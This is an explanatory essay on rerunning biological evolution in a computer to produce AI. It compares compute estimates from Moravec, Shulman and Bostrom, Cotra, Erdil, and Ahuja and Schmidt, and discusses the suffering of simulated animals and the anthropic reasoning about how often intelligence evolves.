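# Rerunning biological evolution in a computer, and the animal suffering it would reproduce

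## What would it mean to rerun evolution in a computer, and why has anyone proposed it?

A rerun of evolution would be a computer simulation in which organisms with nervous systems vary, reproduce and face selection, meant to repeat what natural selection did on Earth. No one has built one on anything like that scale. The idea comes up mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Natural selection produced human beings without foresight, and several writers have taken this as evidence that engineers could build a machine as intelligent as a person. Some have also asked how much computing power it would take to repeat the process directly.

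Natural selection worked through animals that went hungry, fell ill, faced predators and mostly died young. A close enough simulation of the process might reproduce their suffering as well as their brains.

### Variation, selection and a score

The method, which programmers call an evolutionary algorithm, is simple enough to do by hand. It needs a population of candidates, a source of random variation, and a fitness function, which is the test that determines which variants reproduce.

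Suppose a program is meant to produce a row of eight 1s and starts with four random rows: 11010010, 00110001, 01001000 and 00000001. The fitness function counts the 1s, so the rows score 4, 3, 2 and 1. The program keeps the two best rows and replaces the other two with one copy of each survivor. Every digit in a copy has a one-in-eight chance of flipping. Say the copy of 11010010 comes out as 11010110, and the copy of 00110001 comes out as 00100001. The four rows now score 4, 3, 5 and 2, which raises the average from 2.5 to 3.5. In the next round, the rows that scored 5 and 4 survive. After a few dozen rounds the population will usually contain 11111111, even though the digits flip at random, whether or not a flip raises the score.

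In nature the fitness function is survival and breeding, but in a computer it can be any score, and the choice of score largely determines how much computation is needed. Counting eight digits takes almost none. But as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the fitness function typically uses more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. A fitness function for evolving AI would plausibly have to simulate each candidate's brain while it develops, learns and thinks, so each evaluation would involve something like an animal's life instead of a digit count.

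### The argument from evolution to AI

Hans Moravec, a computer scientist then at Stanford, made an early version of the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He noticed that the animals he considered clever were only distantly related to one another. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor that resembled a hydra, a tiny tube of cells with a primitive net of nerves, yet an octopus on film worked out how to pull the cork from a bowl with a lobster inside. Birds do well on learning tests, using forebrain regions that mammals lack. Moravec concluded that intelligence might be easier to construct than people assumed. He compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

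Two years later, Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, put the inference most baldly. He held that if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in living things either, so we must be able to design the equal of anything that evolved. Taken literally, this was false when he wrote it, because no laboratory could build a living cell. It is more plausible as a claim about what engineers can eventually build, but then it gives no date. Moravec (1978) did offer a date in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. He counted about 300 million years from the first neuron to the worm, a similar stretch from worms to "dumb vertebrates", and 300 million more to us. In his timeline, technology produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so by analogy it should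 produce truly smart ones by 2010. He gave no reason why thirty years of engineering should correspond to 300 million years of evolution.

Moravec also estimated the computing power needed to match human vision. He reckoned that the human visual system performs the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations each second, each over an image of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was at least 1.6 million times too slow. This figure covers only running part of one finished brain. Evolution's search for the brain's design, which took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, would need a separate estimate, which Moravec did not give there.

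*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note dated seventeen days after the essay, disputes that speed was the obstacle. Its writer saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, which was a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. The writer thought that existing computers might be enough if somebody programmed them well.

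If the shortage is one of ideas, a faster computer helps only if there is a way to use its speed to find them. Artificial evolution is appealing mostly because, at least in theory, it can do this without the programmer having to understand what the search is looking for.

The philosopher David Chalmers also thinks that the main bottleneck is software. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the evolutionary argument as two premises and a conclusion:

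- (i) Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- (ii) If it did, then we can produce AI before long.
- (iii) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries, a much more cautious timescale than Moravec's. "Defeaters" are anything that would keep people from using the ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument for (ii) is that evolution produced intelligence at this level without forethought, so humans, who have forethought, should in principle be able to do it much faster.

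Chalmers lists several ways to resist. An opponent could hold that evolution had help from some superintelligent being, that its history was too complex for anyone to duplicate, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck. His response is to insert the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises, so that they concern only an evolution that ran on ordinary physical processes without extraordinary good fortune. Premise (ii) then becomes easier to believe. The doubt about luck has moved, though, and has not gone away: a person who suspects that the human lineage was a freak success now denies premise (i), where before they would have denied (ii). Chalmers finds the amended premise plausible. How far the existence of human beings can count as evidence for it is a hard question, because nobody could be around to ask it on a planet where intelligence failed to appear. (This is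 an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.)

Chalmers's argument does not favor any method of building AI, so a reader could accept all of its premises without thinking of simulating animals. He mentions artificial evolution as one route, alongside brain emulation (copying a brain into software neuron by neuron), machine learning and writing the program directly, and he concedes that every route had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010.

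### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom separate the people who reason like this from the people who would actually run the process. They call the two lines of reasoning the argument from problem difficulty and the argument from evolutionary algorithms, and they number the premises so that one can see where the two part ways. Reworded slightly, the argument from problem difficulty goes like this:

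- 1′. Evolution produced human intelligence.
- 2′. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
- 3′. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building a machine of human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- 4′. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
- 5′. So engineers will build such a machine before long.

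"Non-hard" means, roughly, that there is a smooth path of small improvements from the simplest nervous systems to ours, so that most planets with life would end up with something as intelligent as humans. The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps 1′ and 2′ and replaces everything after them:

- 3″. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms (another name for evolutionary algorithms) to repeat, in a time that humans can wait for, all the optimisation that the relevant natural selection carried out.
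- 4″. So running genetic algorithms will before long give results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

Only 3″ calls for an estimate of computation. Premise 3′ compares human engineers with blind selection as designers, and the evidence for it would be about the engineers, such as how fast their problem-solving improves or how often AI researchers find clever shortcuts. Shulman and Bostrom note that this evidence has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone very optimistic about clever shortcuts does not need the example of evolution, since on that view programmers would solve even problems that blind selection could hardly ever solve. The argument from problem difficulty therefore has force only for people who believe engineers can match evolution but would not have believed it without evolution's example.

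Hardware still matters a little in this version, because the program that engineers eventually find has to run on a machine they can afford. Moravec's factor of a million is relevant to that requirement. But nobody has to know how much computation evolution's search took.

Premise 3″ is different because it can fail by a definite amount. If computers could do only a thousandth of the arithmetic needed to reproduce natural selection's work in a human lifetime, the premise would be false by at least a factor of a thousand. Clever or determined engineers could not change that unless they found a way to get the same result with less computation. Assessing the premise therefore requires knowing how much computation the task needs and how fast computers can do it.

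The units for these are easy to mix up. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, for instance one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of such operations a computer does each second. They stand to each other as miles do to miles per hour. The fastest supercomputer when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the Japanese K computer, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, and since a year has roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds, a year's work on it came to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. (Many authors, Shulman and Bostrom among them, write "FLOPS" for the rate, which makes the confusion worse.)

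An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of a hundred. Estimates in this area are so rough that writers often care only about the exponent. Shulman and Bostrom, for example, estimate that finishing a rerun in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of that range is ten trillion times the bottom, a difference of thirteen orders of magnitude, and even the bottom is fifteen orders of magnitude beyond the speed of the K computer.

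### The animals inside the copy

The discussion so far has treated animals as a computational burden. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons because the computer would have to simulate them. But those neurons belonged to animals, and in nature a low fitness score often meant that an animal starved, or that a parasite weakened it until a predator caught it. Deleting a row in the eight-digit program harms nobody, but it is much less clear whether deleting or starving a simulated fish with a working simulated brain would harm the fish.

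Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A dog that burns its paw almost certainly has this capacity, while a thermostat that responds to heat presumably does not. Wild-animal suffering is the suffering of animals in nature from hunger, predators, parasites, disease, weather and early death. Mind crime is Nick Bostrom's term for wrongs done to morally relevant minds that exist inside a computation. An example would be running a program that contained a person in agony, even if whoever ran it only wanted the answer to a question and never looked inside.

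Reruns of evolution could vary widely in how closely they follow natural history. A faithful rerun would keep the animals' brains, bodies, ecology and deaths close to the originals. At the other extreme, a programmer could leave out the ocean and the predators, give each candidate a series of abstract puzzles, and copy the ones that do best. Both count as reruns if the candidates have nervous systems and the aim is to repeat what evolution achieved. The worry about wild-animal suffering is strongest for faithful reruns, but a simpler test does not automatically remove it, since a mind might suffer over puzzles too.

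The two questions also differ in whether they depend on consciousness. For his argument, Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour alone, so his conclusion holds whether or not the resulting machines are conscious. Anyone asking about suffering has to consider consciousness, because a simulated animal that behaves exactly as if it were in pain but feels nothing does not suffer.

Egan's short story *Crystal Nights* (2008) raised the question of animal suffering before the 2012 estimate did. In it, a billionaire named Daniel Cliff owns a computer processor far faster than any other and wants to use it to create conscious AI. He tries to hire Julie Dehghani, the best AI researcher he knows. She tells him that AI is a maze and that speed alone will not get anyone through it, much as the 1976 critic told Moravec. He replies that he plans to evolve the AI. She asks how many sentient creatures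 lived and died on the way to *Homo sapiens*, and how much they suffered. He says that part of her job would be to minimise the suffering. She asks what right they have to inflict any, and leaves.

Cliff goes ahead with someone else. His creatures, the crab-like Phites, live in a simulated world called Sapphire, where he and his chief engineer cull the population by hand. They erase ten million Phites in an instant so that a few thousand promising ones can take over the planet, and Cliff feels no guilt because he thinks nothing could be more painless. He finds the famines harder to excuse. To push the Phites towards language, the engineer blights their main crop and puts new food just beyond their reach, and hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Cliff considers altering their bodies so that starvation kills them faster, but the engineer objects that this would shorten the period of intense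 motivation the famine is meant to create. Cliff tells himself that what they feel is shallow, no more than a reflex.

Then the Phites begin to talk, and Cliff finds an entry for grief in the index of their conversations. He abolishes death that night. He also has to stop nearly all births, because the hardware has no room for a growing population, and this causes new misery. One of the Phites later tells him that their lives would not have been so hard if he had waited for a better machine. In the end they escape, taking the hardware with them.

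The story provides no evidence about real simulations, but in it Cliff waits to stop his simulation until his creatures can speak of grief. No animal before humans could do that, so by his rule nearly all of the hunger and fear in the history he was copying would not have counted.

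## How much computation did animal brains perform over evolutionary history?

Nobody can measure how much arithmetic it would take to repeat natural selection's work, and neurons do no floating-point arithmetic anyway, so the figures that people give are estimates of what it would cost to imitate them. Most estimates multiply three quantities:

total FLOP = neurons alive at a typical moment × seconds since nervous systems appeared × FLOP/s to simulate one neuron

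Multiplying the first two gives a number of neuron-seconds, where a neuron-second is one neuron alive, or simulated, for one second. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, so a fly that lives for ten days has about 9 × 10^10 neuron-seconds. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating the fly's brain for its whole life would take about 9 × 10^13 FLOP. The K computer of 2012 could have done that in under a hundredth of a second, but simulating evolution would be much harder because there have been so many flies.

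Counting in neuron-seconds also doesn't require knowing how long animals live, since ten flies that each live for one day add as much to the total as one fly that lives for ten days.

### Insects

Shulman and Bostrom started with insects because they dominate the mass of animal life on land, with ants alone making up an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of it. They used an estimate of 10^19 insects alive at once. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller species may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, knowing this was generous, and got a total of 10^24 neurons. They then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, from copepods (tiny crustaceans that drift in the sea) to mammals, for a total of 10^25.

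Humans hardly affect this total. Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, each with fewer than 10^11 neurons, so there were fewer than 10^18 human neurons, or less than one in ten million of the total.

For the length of the process, Shulman and Bostrom allowed a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. To finish in one year, the computer has to get through a billion simulated seconds in every real one, which is the same as running 10^34 neurons at normal speed. They give costs for four kinds of neuron model, and the speed each would need follows by multiplication:

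- Models that lump many neurons together cost 1 to 10 FLOP/s for each neuron and need 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s.
- A simple model of a single neuron costs 1,000 FLOP/s and needs 10^37 FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the neuron's electrical currents, costs 1.2 million FLOP/s and needs about 10^40 FLOP/s.
- Multicompartment models, which divide a neuron into many sections and simulate each, cost another three to four orders of magnitude and need about 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP/s.

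The top of Shulman and Bostrom's published range, 10^44 FLOP/s, agrees with this calculation, but the bottom, 10^31, does not. Their least demanding neuron model gives 10^34, a thousand times more. To reach 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to require only a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or one arithmetic operation about every 17 minutes. The error may have come from subtracting the three orders of magnitude for the least demanding models twice, which would give exactly 10^31, but this is a guess.

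The correction widens the gap between the least demanding version of the rerun and the K computer from fifteen orders of magnitude to eighteen. It does not affect Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion, because they already thought a straightforward simulation would stay out of reach even after another century of Moore's law (the historical trend of steadily cheaper computing).

Over the whole year, the simple neuron model comes to about 3 × 10^44 FLOP. The corrected range runs from 3 × 10^41 to about 4 × 10^51.

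### Worms

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher studying AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, based her estimate on a different animal. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six reference points, now called the evolution anchor, was the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons.

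Her inputs are rounder than Shulman and Bostrom's. She put the first nervous systems at about 600 million years ago, when animals split from their nearest relatives, and rounded this to 10^16 seconds. (The exact conversion is nearly 2 × 10^16.) She then took nematodes, a group of mostly microscopic worms, as the typical animal. Estimates of how many are alive at once run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she used 10^21. She assumed that a nematode's nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, noting that *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the nematode that laboratories study most, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons). That is a little over one operation a second for each synapse. So:

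10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra compared the nematodes' computation with that of humans. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, almost as much as the 10^25 of all nematodes. She left humans out of the total because there were far fewer of them during most of evolutionary history, whereas the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. Even if seven billion people had been alive for the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, they would have added less than 0.1% to the total.

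Cotra's omission of the animals between worms and humans is harder to defend. She inferred from those two extremes that small and large brains contribute comparable amounts of computation, then used nematodes to represent all animals. Her estimate therefore has no separate entry for insects or fish. She wrote that she had spent less time on this anchor than on any of the others and that more research could easily improve it.

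### Checking the number of neurons

Neither estimate began with a careful count of neurons. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?*, last updated in 2018, comes closest to one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later advised on Cotra's report, commissioned it. It multiplies a population estimate for each large group of animals by the neuron count of a species chosen to represent that group. This table shows the main results.

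| Animals | Alive at once | Neurons in each | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes and similar sea-floor animals | 4 to 7 × 10^20 | 302 | 1.2 to 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Soil arthropods (mites, springtails, insects) | 10^19 | 5,800 for most; 100,000 to 200,000 for 1 to 5% | 0.7 to 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Fish | up to 3 × 10^16 | about 5 million in the commonest kinds | 0.4 to 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Copepods and other small plankton | 8 × 10^18 | a few hundred | 1.6 × 10^21 |
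| Humans | 7.3 × 10^9 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^20 |
| Wild mammals | 10^11 to 10^12 | about 5 × 10^8 | 0.5 to 5 × 10^20 |
| Wild birds | 2 to 4 × 10^11 | 2.3 × 10^8 | 7 × 10^19 |

The total is between 2 and 5 × 10^23, nearly all of it from nematodes, arthropods and fish. Humans account for well under one per cent.

The author gives higher totals in some places, up to 3 × 10^24. The difference comes almost entirely from the nematodes, which one passage gives as many as 2.7 × 10^24 neurons. The article's worm counts do not support that figure. The larger count is 7.4 × 10^20 worms, which at 302 neurons each have 2.2 × 10^23 neurons in total.

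Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 is therefore too high by a factor of about 20 to 40, or by a factor of three on the article's most generous total. Most of the excess comes from assuming that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly. The great majority of the 10^19 "insects" in the population figures are mites and springtails (wingless relatives of insects, mostly tiny), and in studies of soil samples, larger insects made up less than five per cent. The allowance for all other animals was also too large. Including nematodes and fish multiplies the arthropod total by a little over three, but Shulman and Bostrom multiplied it by ten. Cotra's 10^21 nematodes have 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, which happens to fall in the middle of the range for all animals.

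The count is also uncertain. Nobody had counted a springtail's neurons, so the author estimated 5,800 by scaling down a fruit fly's count by body size. The estimate for soil nematodes comes from samples at twelve sites, mostly from the top ten centimetres of soil, and the author doubled it to allow for deeper ones. For fish, the author assumed the same density of neurons as in a zebrafish's brain. The count omits earthworms, nematodes that live inside other animals, and small animals that live in trees. The author thinks the total could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Shulman and Bostrom's figure could be consistent with an error of that size only if the error applied to the article's higher totals.

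Fossils do not show how many worms there were, so estimating the historical total from a count of living neurons requires a guess about past numbers. Eukaryote Writes Blog gives two guesses. The lower one multiplies 2.3 × 10^23 neurons by the 470 million years since insects appeared, which gives about 10^32 neuron-years. The higher one starts 540 million years ago, when many animal groups appeared in a short time, and assumes that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total mass of plants and animals. It gives 7 × 10^32 neuron-years, which is probably too high because it implies an average of 1.3 × 10^24 neurons alive at once, more than the article's own counts support for today. In neuron-seconds, the two guesses are 3 × 10^39 and 2 × 10^40, compared with 3 × 10^41 for Shulman and Bostrom.

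Vertebrates account for between 1.5 × 10^31 and 5 × 10^31 of the neuron-years, nearly all of them in fish. The estimate for fish starts 360 million years ago, when predatory fish had become common and varied.

### The cost of one neuron

The two sets of neuron counts differ by less than a factor of a hundred, but estimates of the computation needed to simulate a single neuron differ by a factor of ten billion. These estimates vary so much because they depend on how much of the neuron's behaviour the simulation has to reproduce.

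A real neuron receives signals from other neurons through its synapses. If these signals push the voltage across its outer membrane high enough, it fires, sending a pulse to the neurons connected to it. The simplest models do little more than add up the inputs, compare the sum with a threshold, and fire or stay silent. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates how the voltage changes as charged sodium and potassium atoms flow through channels in the membrane. The channels open and close in response to the voltage, so the program has to update several linked equations in very small time steps. This takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, or 1,200 floating-point operations for each simulated millisecond. A multicompartment model does these calculations separately for many stretches of the neuron's branches, because the voltage at the tip of a branch can differ from the voltage at the cell's centre.

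Simulating brains in more detail takes more computation and is not necessarily more useful. Someone who only wants a network that catches food as well as a fish did may not need to track the movement of potassium ions.

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain offer a partial check on these figures. Joe Carlsmith's report, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s based on the brain's known mechanisms. Dividing by 8.6 × 10^10 neurons gives roughly 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron. The simple model lies inside that range and the Hodgkin-Huxley model lies at its top edge. Multicompartment models exceed it by at least three orders of magnitude, and the least computationally demanding models in Shulman and Bostrom's list fall below it by one or two. The check is loose because Carlsmith treats the evidence for his range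 as weak in places, and the published estimates he surveys run from about 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The total depends heavily on the choice of model. Over the last 500 million years, 10^25 neurons would accumulate about 10^41 neuron-seconds. At 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, about eight times Shulman and Bostrom's figure for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the simulation would take about 10^48 FLOP, ten million times Cotra's total. The simple model would take about 10^44 FLOP for the same neurons and period.

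Cotra did not choose a neuron model, but her estimate of 10,000 FLOP/s for a nematode, which has 302 neurons, implies about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Her estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a person implies about 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron, some 350 times more. Most of this difference arises because her estimates in effect scale with the number of synapses. A nematode neuron has about 25 synapses and a human neuron has between 1,000 and 12,000, so both estimates come to roughly one to ten FLOP/s per synapse.

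Cotra's estimate leaves out fish. If a fish neuron takes as much computation to simulate as a human neuron does on her figures, the fish alive at any moment perform between 5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP/s, 50 to 170 times what she allowed for all animals. Over 360 million years, they would add about 10^43 FLOP. This is an upper bound, since fish neurons may well have fewer synapses than ours, but they would need fewer than about 250 each before the fish performed as little computation as the worms. By her own method, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is probably too low, perhaps by one or two orders of magnitude.

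### Why the cells are missing

Nervous systems are a small part of what natural selection produced. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other simple cells) are alive today. Each copies its DNA, builds proteins and adjusts its chemistry to its surroundings, and all of this could be called computation.

"How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?" leaves out evolution before nervous systems because engineers can skip it. Computers run on electricity, so someone trying to evolve intelligence does not have to reinvent the molecules that give cells their energy, though evolving those molecules may have taken a large part of all the selection in Earth's history. The paper also mentions the view that the useful ideas for AI are in the structure of nervous systems. It notes that the computer scientist Eric Baum disagrees, arguing that some useful steps came earlier,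 since the way genomes are organised may itself have helped evolution search efficiently.

Cotra is less comfortable with the omission. She concedes that the earliest animals had so few neurons that simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nerves, and that the precursors of true neurons perhaps ought to count too. Instead of taking the time to work this out, she left her estimate at 10^41 rather than lowering it to reflect the ways she thought engineers could do better than natural selection. She describes this as a fudge to make up for what she had missed.

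Some of the missing computation is in the animals' environment. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a simulation would need a world as well as brains, an objection Sempere raises in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

### Starting from the whole planet

In 2023, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt collected several estimates that avoid counting animals. One of them, described in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose and counts atoms instead. It multiplies one FLOP/s per atom by the 10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people, a factor of a million for other life and the environment, and 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of a million has no stated basis and that one FLOP/s is probably far too little for an atom.

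They were more impressed by an approach that Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, based on energy. The amount of computation that life performed cannot exceed what the available energy allowed. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit: E = kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. Erdil's calculation, as Ahuja and Schmidt report it, runs like this:

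1. Earth's energy budget from the Sun is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
2. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit costs at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the budget would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year.
3. Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which raises the price a hundredfold and removes two orders of magnitude.
4. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three more.
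5. Real physical systems work far above the limit, which removes four or five.
6. Most of the energy never goes into anything that matters to evolution, which removes another two or three.

The deductions total ten to thirteen orders of magnitude and leave 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36, which over a billion years comes to 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

Steps 4 to 6 are guesses, and Ahuja and Schmidt wanted to replace some of the guessing with a measured efficiency. They assumed that a human body, or a human brain, performs more computation per joule than the planet does on average. If so, multiplying the FLOP a person performs per joule by the energy Earth absorbed over a billion years should give an upper bound. They report 1.7 × 10^40 FLOP using the energy in a person's food, and 6 × 10^40 using only the energy the brain consumes. These figures are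 four to five orders of magnitude below Erdil's, and about six below the upper bound of 6 × 10^46 that Ahuja and Schmidt themselves calculated from Landauer's limit.

Following their description does not reproduce the reported figures. A person burns about 100 joules a second, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^13 FLOP per joule of food. Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules, which gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Using the brain's own consumption of about 20 joules a second raises the total to 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Both totals are more than a million times the reported figures and close to the Landauer estimate that those figures were meant to improve on.

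An estimate of 10^40 requires that only about one joule in two or three million went into computing, but the description of the method mentions no such reduction. A reduction that large would not be absurd, since most sunlight warms air, rock and sea, and only a small fraction of the energy that plants capture reaches animals' brains. But the result would then depend on that fraction, which is about as hard to estimate as the number of worms.

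Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses are lower still, at 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37 FLOP. Their estimate based on Landauer's limit ranges from 6 × 10^35 to 6 × 10^46, a spread of eleven orders of magnitude. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. By Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes perform that much computation in two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt take this as a reason to doubt that FLOP are a good measure of what it took for evolution to produce intelligence.

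### The estimates on one scale

In the next table, the totals from Shulman and Bostrom are the computing speeds they give for finishing the simulation in one year, converted into FLOP, with the low end corrected. The rows marked "census" combine neuron-years from Eukaryote Writes Blog with Shulman and Bostrom's figures for the computation needed to simulate a neuron.

| Estimate | Neuron-seconds | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP |
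|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest models | 3 × 10^41 | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple model | 3 × 10^41 | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, Hodgkin-Huxley | 3 × 10^41 | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, multicompartment | 3 × 10^41 | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |
| 10^25 neurons for 500 million years | 10^41 | 10^7 | 10^48 |
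| Cotra (evolution anchor) | 3 × 10^39 (implied) | 33 (implied) | 10^41 |
| Fish only, at Cotra's implied cost for a human neuron | 5 × 10^38 to 2 × 10^39 | 12,000 | 6 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 |
| Census, simple model | 3 × 10^39 to 2 × 10^40 | 1,000 | 3 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 |
| Census, Hodgkin-Huxley | 3 × 10^39 to 2 × 10^40 | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^45 to 3 × 10^46 |
| Erdil, Landauer's limit | none | none | 10^45 |
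| Ahuja and Schmidt, energy in food (upper bound) | none | none | 2 × 10^40 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, energy in the brain (upper bound) | none | none | 6 × 10^40 |

Across the table, estimates of total animal neuron-seconds vary by a factor of about a hundred, and estimates of computation per neuron vary by a factor of about ten billion. But computation per neuron doesn't always account for most of the difference between two estimates. The total from Shulman and Bostrom's simple model is about 3,000 times Cotra's because the model assumes 30 times as much computation per neuron, 30 times as many neurons, and a period three times as long.

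The best-supported inputs are probably the census for neuron-seconds and the human-brain range of 100 to about 1 million FLOP/s per neuron. Multiplying them gives roughly 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^46 FLOP. Cotra's figure is just below this range, Erdil's is within it, and 10^48 is well above it. The low end of the per-neuron range suits nematodes better than fish, because each nematode neuron receives so few connections. A new survey of soil worms might change the total by a factor of two or three, whereas deciding whether a simulated neuron needs its sodium and potassium currents would change it by a factor of more than a thousand.

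## Might evolution have to be rerun many times before intelligence appears?

The totals so far are for one run of natural history. One run was enough on Earth, the only planet whose history we know, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if intelligent life appeared on only one in a billion of the planets that have life, everyone who wondered about the odds would live on one of those planets. They would look back on a history in which evolution succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded nearly everywhere.

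Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with biological sonar. People could have existed on a planet without bats or dolphins, so the presence of sonar on Earth is fair evidence that it is not ridiculously hard to evolve. The presence of intelligence is not the same kind of evidence, because people could only have existed on a planet where it evolved.

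### What a low success rate would cost

Call p the probability that a single rerun ends in human-level intelligence. If runs are independent, one success takes 1/p runs on average. Cotra's evolution anchor estimate is 10^41 FLOP per run, so if p is 1 in 1,000, the average total is 10^44 FLOP over 1,000 runs. There would still be a 37 per cent chance that all 1,000 runs fail, and a 95 per cent chance of at least one success would take about 3,000 runs.

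A run that never produces intelligence contains as many animals as a successful one of the same length. Failed runs may be hard to stop early, because they may look just like successful ones for hundreds of millions of simulated years.

Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme case, which they call Hard Intelligence, where only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces anything as intelligent as humans. At those odds, rerunning evolution until intelligence appeared would take 10^1041 FLOP on average, and the choice of neuron model would hardly matter.

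A rerun could be much more likely than a planet to produce intelligence, though, because it would start with working nervous systems. It would not need whatever luck went into the origin of life and the next few billion years of evolution. The p in the calculation covers only evolution from the first neurons to humans.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people should conclude from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. Suppose you are one of these people, you know how the rooms were filled, and you then learn that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that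 the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as belonging to. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone in the group is in your position either way. Suppose you then see that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Everybody is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

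Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. Tails would create 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number you should think tails 100 times as likely. Seeing the number then shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, so you end up with even odds.

Shulman illustrates SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should bet on tails. The comparison is imperfect because you existed before the call and might not have received it, but there was no earlier time when you could have wondered whether you would exist.

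The estimate of p can differ enormously depending on whether we use SSA or SIA. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that p is 1 and that p is 1 in 10^1000, and that a rerun has the same chance of producing intelligence as a planet does. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence doesn't change these odds, so the expected number of runs is about half of 10^1000. Under SIA, the hypothesis that p is 1 becomes 10^1000 times as likely as the other, because it predicts 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. The expected number of runs is then about two. One comes from the hypothesis that p is 1, and the other comes from the hypothesis that p is 1 in 10^1000, which requires 10^1000 runs but now has a probability of about 1 in 10^1000.

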